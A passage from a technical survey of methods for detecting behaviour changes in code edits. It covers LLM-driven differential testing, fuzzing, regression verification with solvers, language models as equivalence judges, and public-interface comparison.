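ChangeGuard runs the old and new versions of a changed function on their own, up to 300 times. A neural model supplies plausible values for whatever the function would normally get from the rest of the project. Each version gets its own copy of these values, so neither can alter the other's data. The tool then compares return values, changes to the arguments, printed output, calls to other functions, and errors that the programmer wrote the code to raise.

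Gröninger and colleagues labeled 224 real code changes by hand and found that 131 of them changed behavior. ChangeGuard, which runs the old and new code on the same invented values, identified 91 of the 131, while the projects' own tests identified 10. It also flagged 27 of the 93 changes that preserved behavior. Invented values can cause such false alarms by making a function do things it would never do inside its project.

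### How DiffTestGen reaches the changed code

Hu and colleagues' tool, DiffTestGen, has a language model write complete tests that call only a project's public functions, as an outside user would. This avoids running the code in an invented context. The tool then looks for behavioral differences, as defined earlier.

The changed function is often private, meaning that only other code in the same project should call it. DiffTestGen builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which, and works backward from the changed function to find public functions that lead to it. It selects the five public functions with the shortest paths to the changed function and gives the model the import line, parameters and documentation for each one. For example, when a pull request to marshmallow, a Python library for checking and converting data, changed the private function `_run_validator`, one of the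 selected functions was `validate`.

The model writes 20 tests. If a test doesn't parse or calls a private function, DiffTestGen returns it to the model with the error message, up to five times, and then discards it. It runs the remaining tests on both versions and returns any runtime errors in the same way. A test passes this stage if it runs without an error on at least one version, so a test that crashes only on the new code still passes. DiffTestGen also keeps tests that still fail after five attempts, because even a failed run can provide information about the code's behavior and coverage.

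DiffTestGen next measures how much of the edit each test has run. Its measure, *union coverage*, counts changed lines in both versions:

union coverage = (changed lines run in the old version + changed lines run in the new version) / (changed lines in the old version + changed lines in the new version)

Suppose an edit removes two lines and adds six. A test that runs both removed lines in the old version and four of the added lines in the new one has a union coverage of 6/8, or 75%. A measure based on the new version alone would ignore deletions, so it would have no lines to count if an edit only deleted a safety check.

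If some changed lines haven't run, DiffTestGen picks the earlier test that came closest to reaching them. It marks in the source code which lines ran and which didn't, and prompts the model for tests that go further. It stops when the tests cover every changed line or when a round brings no improvement.

Some tests are *flaky*, meaning they give different results on the same code, perhaps because they depend on the clock or random numbers. DiffTestGen runs every test a second time on both versions to find and discard the flaky ones.

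Hu and colleagues compared DiffTestGen with Testora, the tool they built it on, and with partial versions that had only one of DiffTestGen's two additions. They also ran Testora++, a variant that asks for 100 tests at the start instead of 20, to check whether DiffTestGen's advantage came from having more tests. All the tools used GPT-5-mini on 439 pull requests.

| | Pull requests with a difference | Average union coverage | Tests generated |
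|---|---|---|---|
| Testora | 251 | 77.1% | 14,129 |
| Testora++ | 277 | 80.7% | 66,948 |
| Testora with coverage feedback | 261 | 80.7% | 14,988 |
| Testora with access information | 330 | 85.8% | 14,120 |
| DiffTestGen (both additions) | 350 | 92.7% | 15,055 |

Most of the gain came from telling the model how to reach the changed code. Generating over four times as many tests helped far less. For example, one pull request to Keras, a machine-learning library, added a single line to a function, and every test from Testora and Testora++ failed because it tried to import that function from a module that didn't exist.

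Testora, Testora++ and DiffTestGen all failed to expose a difference in 69 of the pull requests, most of which were refactorings, type annotations and similar changes with little or no effect on behavior. In 20 others, Testora or Testora++ found a difference and DiffTestGen did not, so even DiffTestGen, the best of the three, misses differences that a simpler tool can find. Results also depend on the model. On a different set of 34 pull requests, DiffTestGen exposed differences in 21 with GPT-4o-mini and in 28 with GPT-5-mini.

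*Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (2026) describes a newer tool that also runs generated tests on both versions, but first identifies which behavior a pull request should preserve.

### Fuzzing refactored code

*Fuzzing* means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) used it to measure how often language models break code when refactoring it. They took 364 Python functions and short programs from three coding benchmarks and asked six models to make each one faster and, separately, simpler. They also told the models to return the original code if they couldn't change it safely.

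A fuzzer produces raw bytes, so something has to turn the bytes into inputs that the program can accept, such as a sorted list for a search function. In earlier work on the same benchmarks, GPT-4 had proposed rules for valid inputs, and people had checked them. Dristi and Dwyer reused these rules and ran 2,000 inputs on each function and 1,000 on each full program. For an original program C, a refactored program C′ and a set of inputs I, they defined:

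Eq@DFuzz(C, C′) = 1 if C(i) = C′(i) for every i in I, and 0 otherwise

A single mismatch gives a score of 0. By this measure, the share of refactorings that changed the program's behavior ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. Simplifying code was about as risky as making it faster, although simplifying usually takes smaller edits.

Of the 933 refactorings that behaved differently, 202 (21.65%) passed all of the benchmarks' own tests. Having more tests didn't help much. The APPS benchmark has about 21 tests per problem and MBPP has three, but both sets of tests missed about 22% of the behavior changes. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the APPS tests follow the same paths through the code.

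Liang and colleagues warn that both rates depend on their denominators. The models produced 4,368 refactorings, but the analysis covers only the 3,538 that ran without compilation errors or timeouts. The 21.65% is the share of behavior-changing refactorings that still passed the tests. Refactorings that both changed behavior and passed the tests make up 5.7% of all 3,538.

The six models are also old. CodeLlama came out in 2023, GPT-4o in 2024, and the most recent, Olmo-3, in 2025, though Olmo-3 was never among the strongest models.

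### Newer models and newer tools

In *Articulate but Wrong*, Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to convert 60 snippets of Python 2 to Python 3 without changing what the code did. Twenty snippets contained traps. For example, `5 / 2` gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3, so copying the line as is gives a different result. The models changed the code's behavior in 39.7% of their attempts at these 20 snippets.

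Another 20 snippets, such as one that returns `a + b`, needed no conversion, but the models still changed the code's behavior in 7.0% of attempts. Two of the 11 models produced almost 90% of these failures, and six had none. Reddy and colleagues report each model's rate under an anonymous label, so the results don't show directly whether the stronger models did better.

The rates in the same experiment depend heavily on how outputs are compared and how code is extracted from the models' replies. In Python 2, `4 / 2` gives the integer 2, and in Python 3 it gives the decimal number 2.0. Python's `==` treats the two as equal, but Reddy and colleagues counted them as different because code that uses the result as a position in a list would crash on 2.0. With `==`, the rate on the trap snippets falls from 39.7% to about 26.7%. A cruder extraction method would have raised the 7.0% to about 23%,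 because replies it couldn't parse would have counted as changes in behavior.

GPT-5.1 is no longer current either. For models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, the best evidence still comes from Cuadron and Gupta, who used hidden tests and didn't compare the old and new code on generated inputs.

*DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) uses a language model to write the code that turns a fuzzer's bytes into inputs, which people used to have to write. The tool tries this code on 100 random byte strings and returns it to the model if the code crashes or the original program fails on any of the inputs. The fuzzer then keeps altering the bytes, guided by which lines and branches they reach in either the original or the new program. It stops after 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds.

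DIFUZZI reports the share of inputs on which the two programs agree. Dristi and Dwyer tested it on 500 pairs of Python and Java programs, using the benchmarks' large test suites to establish which pairs differed. When one program was a copy of the other with a single small fault, DIFUZZI detected all the differing pairs, as did the language model Kimi K2.5, which judged the same pairs by reading them. When the programs were separate solutions to the same problem, DIFUZZI detected 92% of the differing pairs and Kimi detected 82%. When Kimi had to name inputs that would expose a difference between separate solutions, 14% of its answers were wrong. DIFUZZI can't make this mistake because it has already run both programs on the inputs it names.

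In *SemaDiff*, Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) worked with 183 commits from seven Java projects. Every commit involved some refactoring, which often renames things, and a test that calls a method by its old name won't compile on the new version. SemaDiff therefore tests unchanged code that calls the changed code. In half the cases the project contained no such code, because libraries are written for other programs to call. In those cases, SemaDiff has a model write a small class that calls the changed code, adds the class to both versions, and generates tests for it.

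The tool detected 53 of the 95 commits that changed behavior and flagged none of the 88 that preserved it. Nearly all detections came through the generated classes. Every difference the tool reported was real, but some may have been intended, since the 95 commits included intended changes.

Ayub and colleagues also asked three models directly whether each commit changed behavior. All three were more accurate overall than SemaDiff (78–86% of answers correct, against 76%) because they missed fewer changes. But 16–19% of the commits they flagged had not changed behavior, and their warnings don't include an input that a developer could run to check.

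### Comparing a model's patch with the human one

When the request is a bug fix, the old version is wrong on exactly the inputs that the issue concerns. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) therefore compared each model's patch with the developers' reference patch. Both patches are supposed to make the requested change, so if the model has made it correctly, any remaining differences in behavior are outside that change.

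Wang and colleagues studied 877 patches by three agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in the original pull request. When the researchers ran every test file in each project, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. In one Django task, the agent had to restore an older way of encoding session data. Its patch passed the benchmark's tests but failed another file's test of the function that decodes the data.

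Their tool, PatchDiff, then had a model write tests that pass under one patch and fail under the other. It traces how the project's tests reach the changed code and targets the first project function that each test calls, because developers usually have clear expectations of such functions. PatchDiff found a distinguishing test for 260 patches (29.6%). The developers' full test suite had missed 215 of these. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) observes that the two checks therefore find partly different failures.

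Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. In 36 of them (46.8%), the model and the developers had changed the same behavior in different ways. In 21 (27.3%), the difference came from something that the model had changed and the developers had left alone. The reverse, a change that the model had left out, occurred in only four. (In the remaining 16, the two patches had nothing in common.)

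They judged 22 of the 77 patches (28.6%) to be certainly wrong and four to be correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, mostly because the issue didn't specify the behavior in question. Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 fixed the issue but broke something else, and three made changes unrelated to the issue.

One of the 11 concerns SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Creating a point with automatic evaluation off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even when the coordinates were ordinary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the unwanted error but also let the library accept points with imaginary coordinates.

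These 14 patches contain unintended behavior changes. If the sample is typical, about 47 of the 877 patches, or 5%, would too, and some of the 51 undecided patches could raise that number. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* cautions that such projections depend on the study's sampling assumptions. The agents also date from 2025 or earlier. PatchDiff suits benchmarks better than daily work because it needs a correct patch to compare with.

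### What the comparison can miss

Differential testing can't find a difference in code that it never runs, and running the code is not always enough. Edit B replaced one line of code with another. A test that calls `parse_price("12.50")` runs both lines, so its union coverage is 100%, and DiffTestGen would not prompt the model for more tests. It catches edit B only if the model, which can see the diff, includes the empty string in its first batch of tests.

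Models are uneven at choosing such inputs. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) found that they rely heavily on the surface form of the code, so even restructuring that preserved behavior could disrupt the tests they wrote.

Tests aimed only at the changed functions can miss damage in functions that depend on them. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a Django task in which the correct patch updates two functions, `escape()` and `urlize()`, to keep them consistent. An agent updated only `escape()`, leaving `urlize()` written for the old format, and the patch passed every test. Comparing the outputs of `urlize()` before and after the patch could reveal the damage, while the same comparison for `escape()` would show only the change the developers wanted. PatchDiff and SemaDiff also test callers of the changed code, but PatchDiff tests at most ten functions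 per patch.

Side effects are harder to compare than return values. DIFUZZI compares only what a function returns or a program prints, and ignores files and global state. Ayub and colleagues give an example from an Apache library, in which a refactoring made `getTokenList()` return a view of the object's internal array instead of a fresh copy of the list. Both lists have the same contents, so comparing the returned values shows no difference. But a caller that adds an item to the list now gets an error, and one that replaces an item silently changes the object. A test has to modify the returned list to expose this.

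Nondeterminism can produce false alarms. Suppose a test gives an odd result in one run out of ten on either version. DiffTestGen would report a false difference if both runs on one version were normal and both runs on the other were odd. The chance is 2 × 0.9² × 0.1², or about 1.6%, which adds up over thousands of tests. PatchDiff repeats each distinguishing test 20 times on each patch, which makes false differences much rarer. But a tool that discards unstable tests also leaves the unstable parts of a program unchecked.

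Invalid inputs cause false alarms too. Two of the four correct patches in Wang and colleagues' sample were suspected only because a test used an input for which the program's behavior is undefined. A strict rule for valid inputs leads to missed behavior changes instead. DIFUZZI treats an input as valid only if the original program handles it without failing. The old `parse_price` fails on an empty string, so DIFUZZI would prompt the model for a generator that avoids empty strings and would then probably miss edit B.

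### What a thousand matching results mean

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently at random from some source, and the old and new versions agree on all of them. If p is the probability that they differ on a single input from that source, the chance of n agreements in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely such a run becomes. Setting the chance to 5% gives the largest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

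(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the versions agree on all of 1,000 inputs, the tester can be 95% confident that they differ on at most about 0.3% of inputs. If they agree on all of 2,000, the limit falls to 0.15%. Inputs inside R don't count toward n, since the versions are supposed to differ there. For the order module, the tester would leave out every string with a comma.

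The bound applies only to inputs from the same source as those tested. A generator that writes prices with two decimals never produces an empty string, so Edit B matches the old code on all its prices and would still match after a million runs. If 2% of the shop's real orders contain an item without a price, the new code mishandles 2% of orders, even though the bound of 0.3% is correct for the generator's inputs.

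A generator that picks a random length from 0 to 10 and then that many random characters would produce an empty string about once in 11 tries, which would quickly expose edit B. But nearly all its other strings would be nonsense on which both versions raise the same error, much like McKeeman's random characters, so it would hardly test ordinary prices.

A shop could replay last month's orders instead. The bound would then apply to the orders customers actually place, as long as next month's are similar. Even so, if the shop takes 10,000 orders a day, a bound of 0.3% still allows the versions to differ on up to 30 of them. The test can also easily miss rare differences. If the versions differ on one order in a million, 1,000 random orders have only about a 0.1% chance of including one where they differ.

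The formula doesn't apply to coverage-guided fuzzers or model-written tests, because neither draws inputs independently from a fixed source. They are worth using because they often find differences sooner than random sampling would, but when they find none, that result doesn't give a failure rate. Some of the refactorings that Dristi and Dwyer counted as equivalent may therefore still differ from the original on an input that the fuzzer never tried, and ruling that out for every allowed input requires a proof.

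## The case for proving that two versions are equivalent

Edit A deletes the commas from a price before converting it. If the string has no comma, `float` receives the same string as before and gives the same result. This argument covers every string without a comma, including those that nobody would think to test.

People who favor proof argue that no amount of testing or fuzzing can match its coverage. In *Automating Regression Verification*, Felsing, Grebing and colleagues (2014) add that a proof saves the work of writing and maintaining a test suite. They still recommend tests for properties that a proof about results doesn't cover, such as speed.

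Lahiri (2015), in *Differential and cross-version program verification*, describes equivalence checking for hardware as almost a solved problem, with commercial tools that engineers run routinely after optimizing a circuit's timing. Equivalence checking is harder for software, partly because most changes to a program are supposed to change what it does.

### Why no checker can settle every pair

Consider these two functions, where `P` is any program and `halts_within(P, n)` runs it for n steps and returns whether it finished:

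```python
def old(n):
    return 0

def new(n):
    return 1 if halts_within(P, n) else 0
```

Both functions always return a result. If `P` runs forever, `new` returns 0 for every n, so the two are equivalent. If `P` finishes after, say, a billion steps, they differ from n = 1,000,000,000 onward. A checker that answered correctly for every such pair could therefore determine whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Equivalence is thus *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every pair of programs and always stop.

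A checker can be useful even if it fails to prove some equivalent versions equivalent, a limitation logicians call incompleteness. Strichman and Godlin accept this limitation in *Regression Verification* because it lets them build their method from existing tools.

### Why similar versions are easier to compare

Verifying a single program requires a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. Strichman and Godlin argue that writing one is often as hard as writing the code. They instead use the old version as the specification, as regression testing does, and call this approach *regression verification*. A full specification of `order_total` would have to describe how each floating-point addition rounds, whereas comparing two versions only requires showing that they add the same numbers in the same order.

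In a journal article with the same main title, Godlin and Strichman give two more reasons why close versions are easier to compare. First, the problem splits naturally into pairs of functions. Second, to reason about a loop, a tool needs an *invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass. Finding one is usually the hard part of a proof, but two similar loops often have an obvious one, namely that their variables have equal values.

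Felsing and colleagues give an example in which the invariant is only slightly harder to find. Two functions add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The old one, g₁(n), computes g₁(n − 1) + n. The new one carries a running total s and computes g₂(n, s) = g₂(n − 1, n + s). To verify them separately, a tool would have to discover that both compute n(n + 1)/2. To compare them, it needs only this relation:

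g₁(n) + s = g₂(n, s)

At n = 0 both sides equal s. If the relation holds for n − 1, then g₁(n) + s = g₁(n − 1) + (n + s) = g₂(n − 1, n + s) = g₂(n, s), so it also holds for n. Setting s to 0 shows that the two functions agree. A solver found the relation without help in about three seconds.

The effort of proving equivalence therefore depends mainly on how much the versions differ and much less on their length. This helps with a one-line fix in a large project. It helps less when a model rewrites half a function to fix one line, because the rewriting removes the similarity that the method relies on.

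### From a pair of functions to a formula

*Methods to Improve Completeness of Regression Verification* (Veitsman, 2016) describes how the Regression Verification Tool (RVT) compares two C programs. RVT first turns every loop into a recursive function so that it has only one kind of repetition to handle. It then pairs the old functions with the new ones and works upward from functions that call no others. If two paired functions have the same text and their callees agree, RVT immediately marks them as equivalent.

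When a changed function calls one that RVT has already marked, RVT replaces the call in both versions with the same *uninterpreted function*, a placeholder known only to return equal results for equal arguments. The solver then doesn't have to analyze the callee's code.

Recursive calls get a placeholder too, which amounts to a proof by induction. RVT assumes that the inner calls agree and checks that the outer calls then agree as well. Veitsman's example is a pair of functions that compute the greatest common divisor of two non-negative integers. They use different variables and test for zero in different ways. With U as the placeholder, both reduce to the same rule for inputs a and b:

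- if b is 0, return a
- otherwise, return U(b, a mod b)

Finally, RVT writes a small program that calls both versions on the same arbitrary input and asserts that the results are equal. A tool called CBMC translates this program into a logical formula and searches for an input that violates the assertion. *SymDiff* (Lahiri, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2012) introduced a tool of the same name that does similar work on Boogie, an intermediate language into which other tools can translate C, C# and x86 machine code. The tool passes its formulas to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a formula about data such as numbers and arrays.

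The search can end in three ways. If the solver shows that no input can make the results differ, the tool has proved the pair equivalent. If the solver finds such an input, the tool reports it as a counterexample, which a programmer can run on both versions. If the solver runs out of time or memory, or the code uses something the tool can't translate, the answer is unknown.

A successful proof can leave some behavior changes undetected. RVT proves *partial equivalence*, which requires equal results only when both versions finish. An edit that makes a function hang forever would pass, so RVT has a separate method for checking termination. Edit B would also pass if the translation treated an error as a run that never finishes, because the old code never returns a value for an empty string.

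### The proof for `parse_price`

None of these tools reads Python, but the method is easy to follow by hand. Let F be the placeholder for `float`, and let errors count as results. For edit A, the solver looks for a string s without a comma such that:

F(s) ≠ F(s with its commas deleted)

If a string s has no commas, deleting commas leaves it unchanged, so the condition becomes F(s) ≠ F(s), which is impossible. Edit A is therefore equivalent to the original on all such strings.

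The proof for `order_total` follows from this. If no price in the order has a comma, both versions start from the same total and add the same number on each pass, so their totals stay equal. The proof doesn't depend on how floating-point addition rounds. It would correctly fail if the edit had also replaced the loop with `sum`.

After edit B, the result is F(0) if s is empty and F(s) otherwise. The search leaves the empty string as the only input on which the two versions could differ, and running both on it confirms that they do.

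Placeholders can also produce false alarms. Suppose an edit changed `float(s)` to `float(s.strip(" "))`. The added call removes spaces from both ends of the string, but `float` ignores those spaces anyway, so the behavior stays the same. F, the placeholder for `float`, doesn't include that fact, so the solver would report a difference on `" 5"`. Someone would have to add the fact or run the counterexample and dismiss it.

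### Someone has to write the condition

Both proofs left out strings with commas. Without that condition, edit A fails as well. The answer depends on the condition as much as on the edit:

| Strings on which the versions must agree | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| All strings | Fails on `"1,299.00"` | Fails on `"1,299.00"` |
| Strings without a comma | Equivalent | Fails on the empty string |
| Non-empty strings without a comma | Equivalent | Equivalent |
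| Strings that the old code accepted | Equivalent | Equivalent |

The last two conditions look reasonable, but an edit that gives items away for free would pass either one with a valid proof. A solver can't detect that a condition is too narrow, because it checks only the formula it receives.

Strichman and Godlin foresaw part of this problem. They proposed having the user check whether each counterexample is a bug or a legitimate change. One intended change can produce an enormous number of counterexamples (here, every price with a comma would be one), so they planned to let users describe the permitted changes in a formula.

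Felsing and colleagues also allow the two versions to differ in a way that the user specifies, which they call relational equivalence. For the order module, the user could require that new(s) = old(s with its commas deleted) for every string s. This formula covers both the requested edit and the behavior to preserve. Edit A satisfies it, while edit B fails on the empty string and on a lone comma. But writing the formula is nearly the same as writing edit A, and for a larger feature the user would have to do the specification work that regression verification was meant to avoid.

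Some weaker requirements don't depend on the request. SymDiff can check that the new version never violates an assertion, such as a memory-safety check, on an input where the old version violated none. Lahiri's example is a C loop that copies a string. The correct version checks for remaining space before reading the next character, while the faulty version reads first. SymDiff finds an input on which only the faulty version fails, with a size of 0 and a null source pointer.

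It can also prove, without needing the buffer's length, that the reverse edit, from the faulty version to the correct one, introduces no new memory error. This works well for crashes, but it would not catch edit B, which replaces a failure with a wrong number.

### How often a solver reaches an answer

Compilers provide the largest supply of program pairs that should be equivalent. LLVM, which compiles C, Rust, Swift and other languages, repeatedly rewrites code to make it faster. Proving millions of lines of compiler code correct is impractical, but a tool can compare each function before and after an optimization, which is called *translation validation*. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents a fully automatic tool for this.

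Alive2 checks *refinement*, a one-way form of equivalence in which the new code may produce only results that the old code could also have produced. One input may have several permitted results because LLVM leaves the results of some operations open. If every result is fixed, refinement is the same as equivalence.

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own tests, which normally pass, and reported 47 compiler bugs. By the time they published, developers had fixed 28. In one case, which few people would have written a test for, LLVM had deleted a seemingly harmless addition of 0.0 after a multiplication. In floating-point arithmetic, −0.0 + 0.0 is 0.0, so without the addition the result could be −0.0 instead of 0.0.

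The results on whole programs were more mixed. Lopes and colleagues compiled five programs, including the compression tool gzip and the database SQLite, and gave the solver one minute and one gigabyte of memory for each query. Adding up their counts for the five programs gives:

| Outcome | Pairs of functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of refinement | 5,364 | 22% |
| Counterexample | 84 | 0.3% |
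| Out of time | 5,472 | 23% |
| Out of memory | 462 | 2% |
| Feature that Alive2 didn't support | 12,840 | 53% |

More than three quarters of the pairs ended without an answer. Extra time barely helped, since the number of definite answers leveled off at about one minute. Lopes and colleagues checked all 84 counterexamples by hand and traced most of them to a real mistake in LLVM. A tool like this rarely raises a false alarm, but a developer who relied on it alone would wait a long time on most functions and often get no answer.

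The 22% also come with a qualification because Alive2 *unrolls* loops, meaning it copies the loop body a fixed number of times and ignores longer runs. Its proofs cover every input that stays within that bound. If it unrolls a loop 64 times, for example, it misses a difference between two versions that first appears on the hundredth pass.

### Loops, memory and libraries

RVT doesn't have this bound, but it needs the two versions to loop or recurse in step. Veitsman gives two factorial functions that always return the same result, though one stops at n = 1 and the other at n = 0. After RVT inserts the placeholder U, the first returns 1 for n = 1 and the second returns 1 × U(0). U(0) could be any value, so the proof fails. It fails in a similar way if one version adds numbers one at a time and the other adds them in pairs.

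Veitsman fixes the problem with the factorial functions by checking the inputs that end the recursion in either version separately, with the real code, and using the placeholder only for the rest. At the time, neither SymDiff nor the other equivalence checkers could prove such pairs equivalent.

Lahiri lists reversing a loop and merging two loops among the changes for which SymDiff couldn't prove equivalence, and says people seldom make such complicated changes by hand. Language models may make them more often. In edit C, a loop that strips commas one character at a time replaces code that had no loop, so the old version has no loop to pair it with. A person can prove equivalence without much difficulty by using the fact that, on a string without a comma, the loop has copied exactly the first k characters after k passes. An automatic tool has to find that invariant itself or return "unknown".

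Memory also makes equivalence hard to prove. Two versions may build identical lists at different addresses, so comparing their pointers, which hold those addresses, would wrongly show a difference. Even within one version, Lee, Kim and colleagues explain in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model*, a verifier without further information must assume that each read or write through a pointer could touch any object in memory. As a result, the number of cases to check grows quickly.

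Library calls were among the most common reasons Alive2 failed to reach a result, because it had no description of some functions for handling strings and reading files. The tool by Felsing and colleagues avoids much of this problem by mainly covering programs that work on integers. It also treats integers as unbounded, so its proofs ignore overflow, which occurs when a result is too large for a C variable to hold.

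The proof about edit A assumes that `float` is the built-in function and that `s` is an ordinary string. But a Python program can redefine `float` or pass an instance of a string subclass whose `replace` method behaves differently. A checker has to exclude such cases or search the whole project for them.

*Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi, 2026) describes a real failure of this kind in TextBlob, a language-processing library. TextBlob's `WordList` class had its own `extend` method, which converted each new string into a `Word` object. The refactoring tool Rope removed that method. Calls to `extend` still ran without error because Python used the ordinary list's method instead, but they now added plain strings to the list.

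### Language models as judges

A language model has none of these restrictions. It can compare two versions in any language, with any library, and answer within seconds. But its answer is only a judgment, and a wrong verdict of "equivalent" looks just like a correct one. A proof is wrong only if the solver, the translation or an assumption is wrong.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately models judge whether two programs are equivalent. Their benchmark, *EquiBench*, has 2,400 pairs of programs in six categories, each with 200 equivalent and 200 inequivalent pairs. They generated the pairs automatically and asked 17 models for a yes-or-no answer on equivalence, so random guessing would score 50%.

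| Category | How the two programs differ | Best model | Average of 17 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code (C) | One lacks some statements, which may or may not matter. | 68.8% | 47.9% |
| Graphics-card code (CUDA) | A compiler has arranged the calculation differently. | 62.3% | 52.4% |
| Machine code (x86-64) | A search program has looked for faster instructions. | 84.5% | 65.8% |
| Contest solutions (Python) | They use different algorithms. | 84.2% | 67.3% |
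| Renamed variables (Python) | They use different variable names. | 91.5% | 76.4% |
| Both (Python) | They use different algorithms and names. | 83.2% | 67.0% |

OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest overall score, 78.0%. On the CUDA programs, it recognized 90.5% of the inequivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones, apparently because it classified programs that look very different as behaving differently. If it had been used to check edits, it would have flagged almost three quarters of the harmless rewrites in that category.

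o3-mini also missed real differences. Li and colleagues took an equivalent CUDA pair that o3-mini had classified correctly and removed a line that makes parallel threads wait for each other. The programs were no longer equivalent, but o3-mini still answered that they were. It gave the right answer only after a hint about the missing line.

No model in the EquiBench results is newer than January 2025, so the results show which pairs are hard but are weak evidence of what current models can do. Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, tested newer models on 226 real bugs in the refactoring tools of three Java editors. In 185 cases the refactored program no longer compiled, and in 41 it compiled but behaved differently. GPT-5.4 identified 93.8% of the bugs on its first attempt, and GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that runs on a desktop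 computer, identified 80.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best.

One of the bugs came from IntelliJ IDEA, which had moved some code into a new method. The original program read the first element of a list only after checking a condition. The new program read that element before the check, to pass it to the method, and crashed if the list was empty. According to Gheyi and colleagues, even experienced IntelliJ developers didn't understand the problem from the first bug report.

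For the 41 changes in behavior, an answer counted only if the model also wrote a test that gave different outcomes on the two versions. Both GPT models did this for 38 of the 41 on the first attempt. Anyone can run such a test to confirm that the versions differ, but the requirement doesn't help verify an answer of "equivalent".

These scores contain no information about false alarms, because every case was a bug. The programs were also short, at 28 lines or fewer.

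Oliveira and colleagues did include harmless edits. They took 217 refactorings that Rope had made in TextBlob and asked an experienced Python developer to judge from each diff whether behavior had changed. The developer found that it had in 64 of them. GPT-OSS-20B, by majority vote over three answers, caught 91% of those 64, but a third of the refactorings it flagged were ones the developer had judged harmless. The refactorings still exposed 13 distinct bugs in Rope, and its maintainers accepted 12 of the reports.

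A stronger model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, caught all 64 but flagged 197 of the 217 refactorings. Only 32% of its warnings matched the developer's judgment, hardly better than the 29% it would have scored by flagging every refactoring.

Many of the other 133 warnings had a plausible basis. In one refactoring, Rope had moved a line into a new method, and GPT-5.2 warned, correctly in principle, that a subclass could override that method and change the output. The developer, who judged only what the diff showed, saw no such subclass and called the edit safe. Like the solver, the model needed someone to specify which uses of the code count. Without that, a more capable judge may just find more ways an edit could matter.

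### The cost of proof

Proof has long taken too much work to be practical for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, the kernel (core) of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Lahiri notes that verification has mostly succeeded for a few expert users or for narrow kinds of property. Comparing versions can take much less work. Lahiri gives the example of proving that a program stays safe after an optimization that gives up some precision for speed. An earlier proof took 300 lines in Coq, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. With SymDiff, a tool for comparing versions, it took four logical statements.

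Language models could further reduce the effort by writing the proofs. This is more reliable than asking a model for its opinion on whether two versions are equivalent, because a separate program checks every step of the proof. A mistake by the model leads to a rejected proof rather than a false guarantee, so the model can fail many times as long as it eventually produces a proof that passes.

A model could also suggest only the invariants and let a solver complete the proof, which might resolve some of the pairs that solvers can't currently decide. Easier proofs would not be enough for edit B, however, because even if a model proved it equivalent to the old code on every non-empty string without a comma, someone would still have to notice that this condition excludes the empty price.

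## The case for comparing the public interface

Edit D, which renames the parameter `tax`, does its damage in other files, where any call that writes `tax=` now fails.

Other code normally uses a module through its public names, so a change that breaks other people's programs often does so through those names. A program can list the names before and after the edit and compare the lists, without tests, inputs or a solver. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, reports that Java tools can make this comparison for large libraries in seconds.

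Library updates commonly break the code that depends on them. *Understanding Breaking Changes in the Wild* (2023) updated the outdated dependencies of 18,415 Java packages and found that 11.58% of the updates broke the package that used them. *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem* (2024) cites a much lower figure for changes in behavior, which made a user's tests fail in 2.30% of version updates. Tests can miss changes in behavior they don't check, so the real gap between the two figures is probably smaller.

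In npm, the package collection for JavaScript, however, most breaking changes leave the interface unchanged. Chen, Bi and colleagues cite a count of 1,519 breaking changes there, of which 1,034 (68.1%) changed only behavior. Even a perfect interface checker would have missed those 1,034.

### From two files to two lists

A basic comparison takes very little code. This function reads the text of a Python module and lists its public functions with their parameters, skipping names that start with an underscore, which Python programmers use to mark something as private:

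```python
import ast

def interface(source):
    return {f.name: ast.unparse(f.args)
            for f in ast.parse(source).body
            if isinstance(f, ast.FunctionDef)
            and not f.name.startswith("_")}
```

For the old order module, it lists `parse_price` with the parameter `s` and `order_total` with `items, tax=0.2`. Edits A, B and C produce the same list. Edit D changes the `order_total` entry to `items, tax_rate=0.2`.

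This check can't detect edit B because that edit changes only the body of `parse_price`, and the list doesn't include function bodies. For the same reason, the check raises no false alarm over edit C, no matter how much text that edit rewrites.

A full checker also lists classes, attributes, types and *base classes*, the classes that a class inherits from. It pairs each old item with the new item of the same name. It reports an item without a partner as a removal or an addition, and a pair that differs as a modification. It therefore reports Edit D as the removal of `tax` and the addition of `tax_rate`, because nothing in the lists shows that they are the same parameter.

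### Which changes count as breaking

The checker looks up each difference in a fixed set of rules. AexPy, a checker for Python that Du and Ma presented in 2022, has 42 of them. AexPy's *change spec* grades each kind of change as compatible or as a low, medium or high risk to callers:

| Change | Grade |
|---|---|
| The module gains a function. | Compatible |
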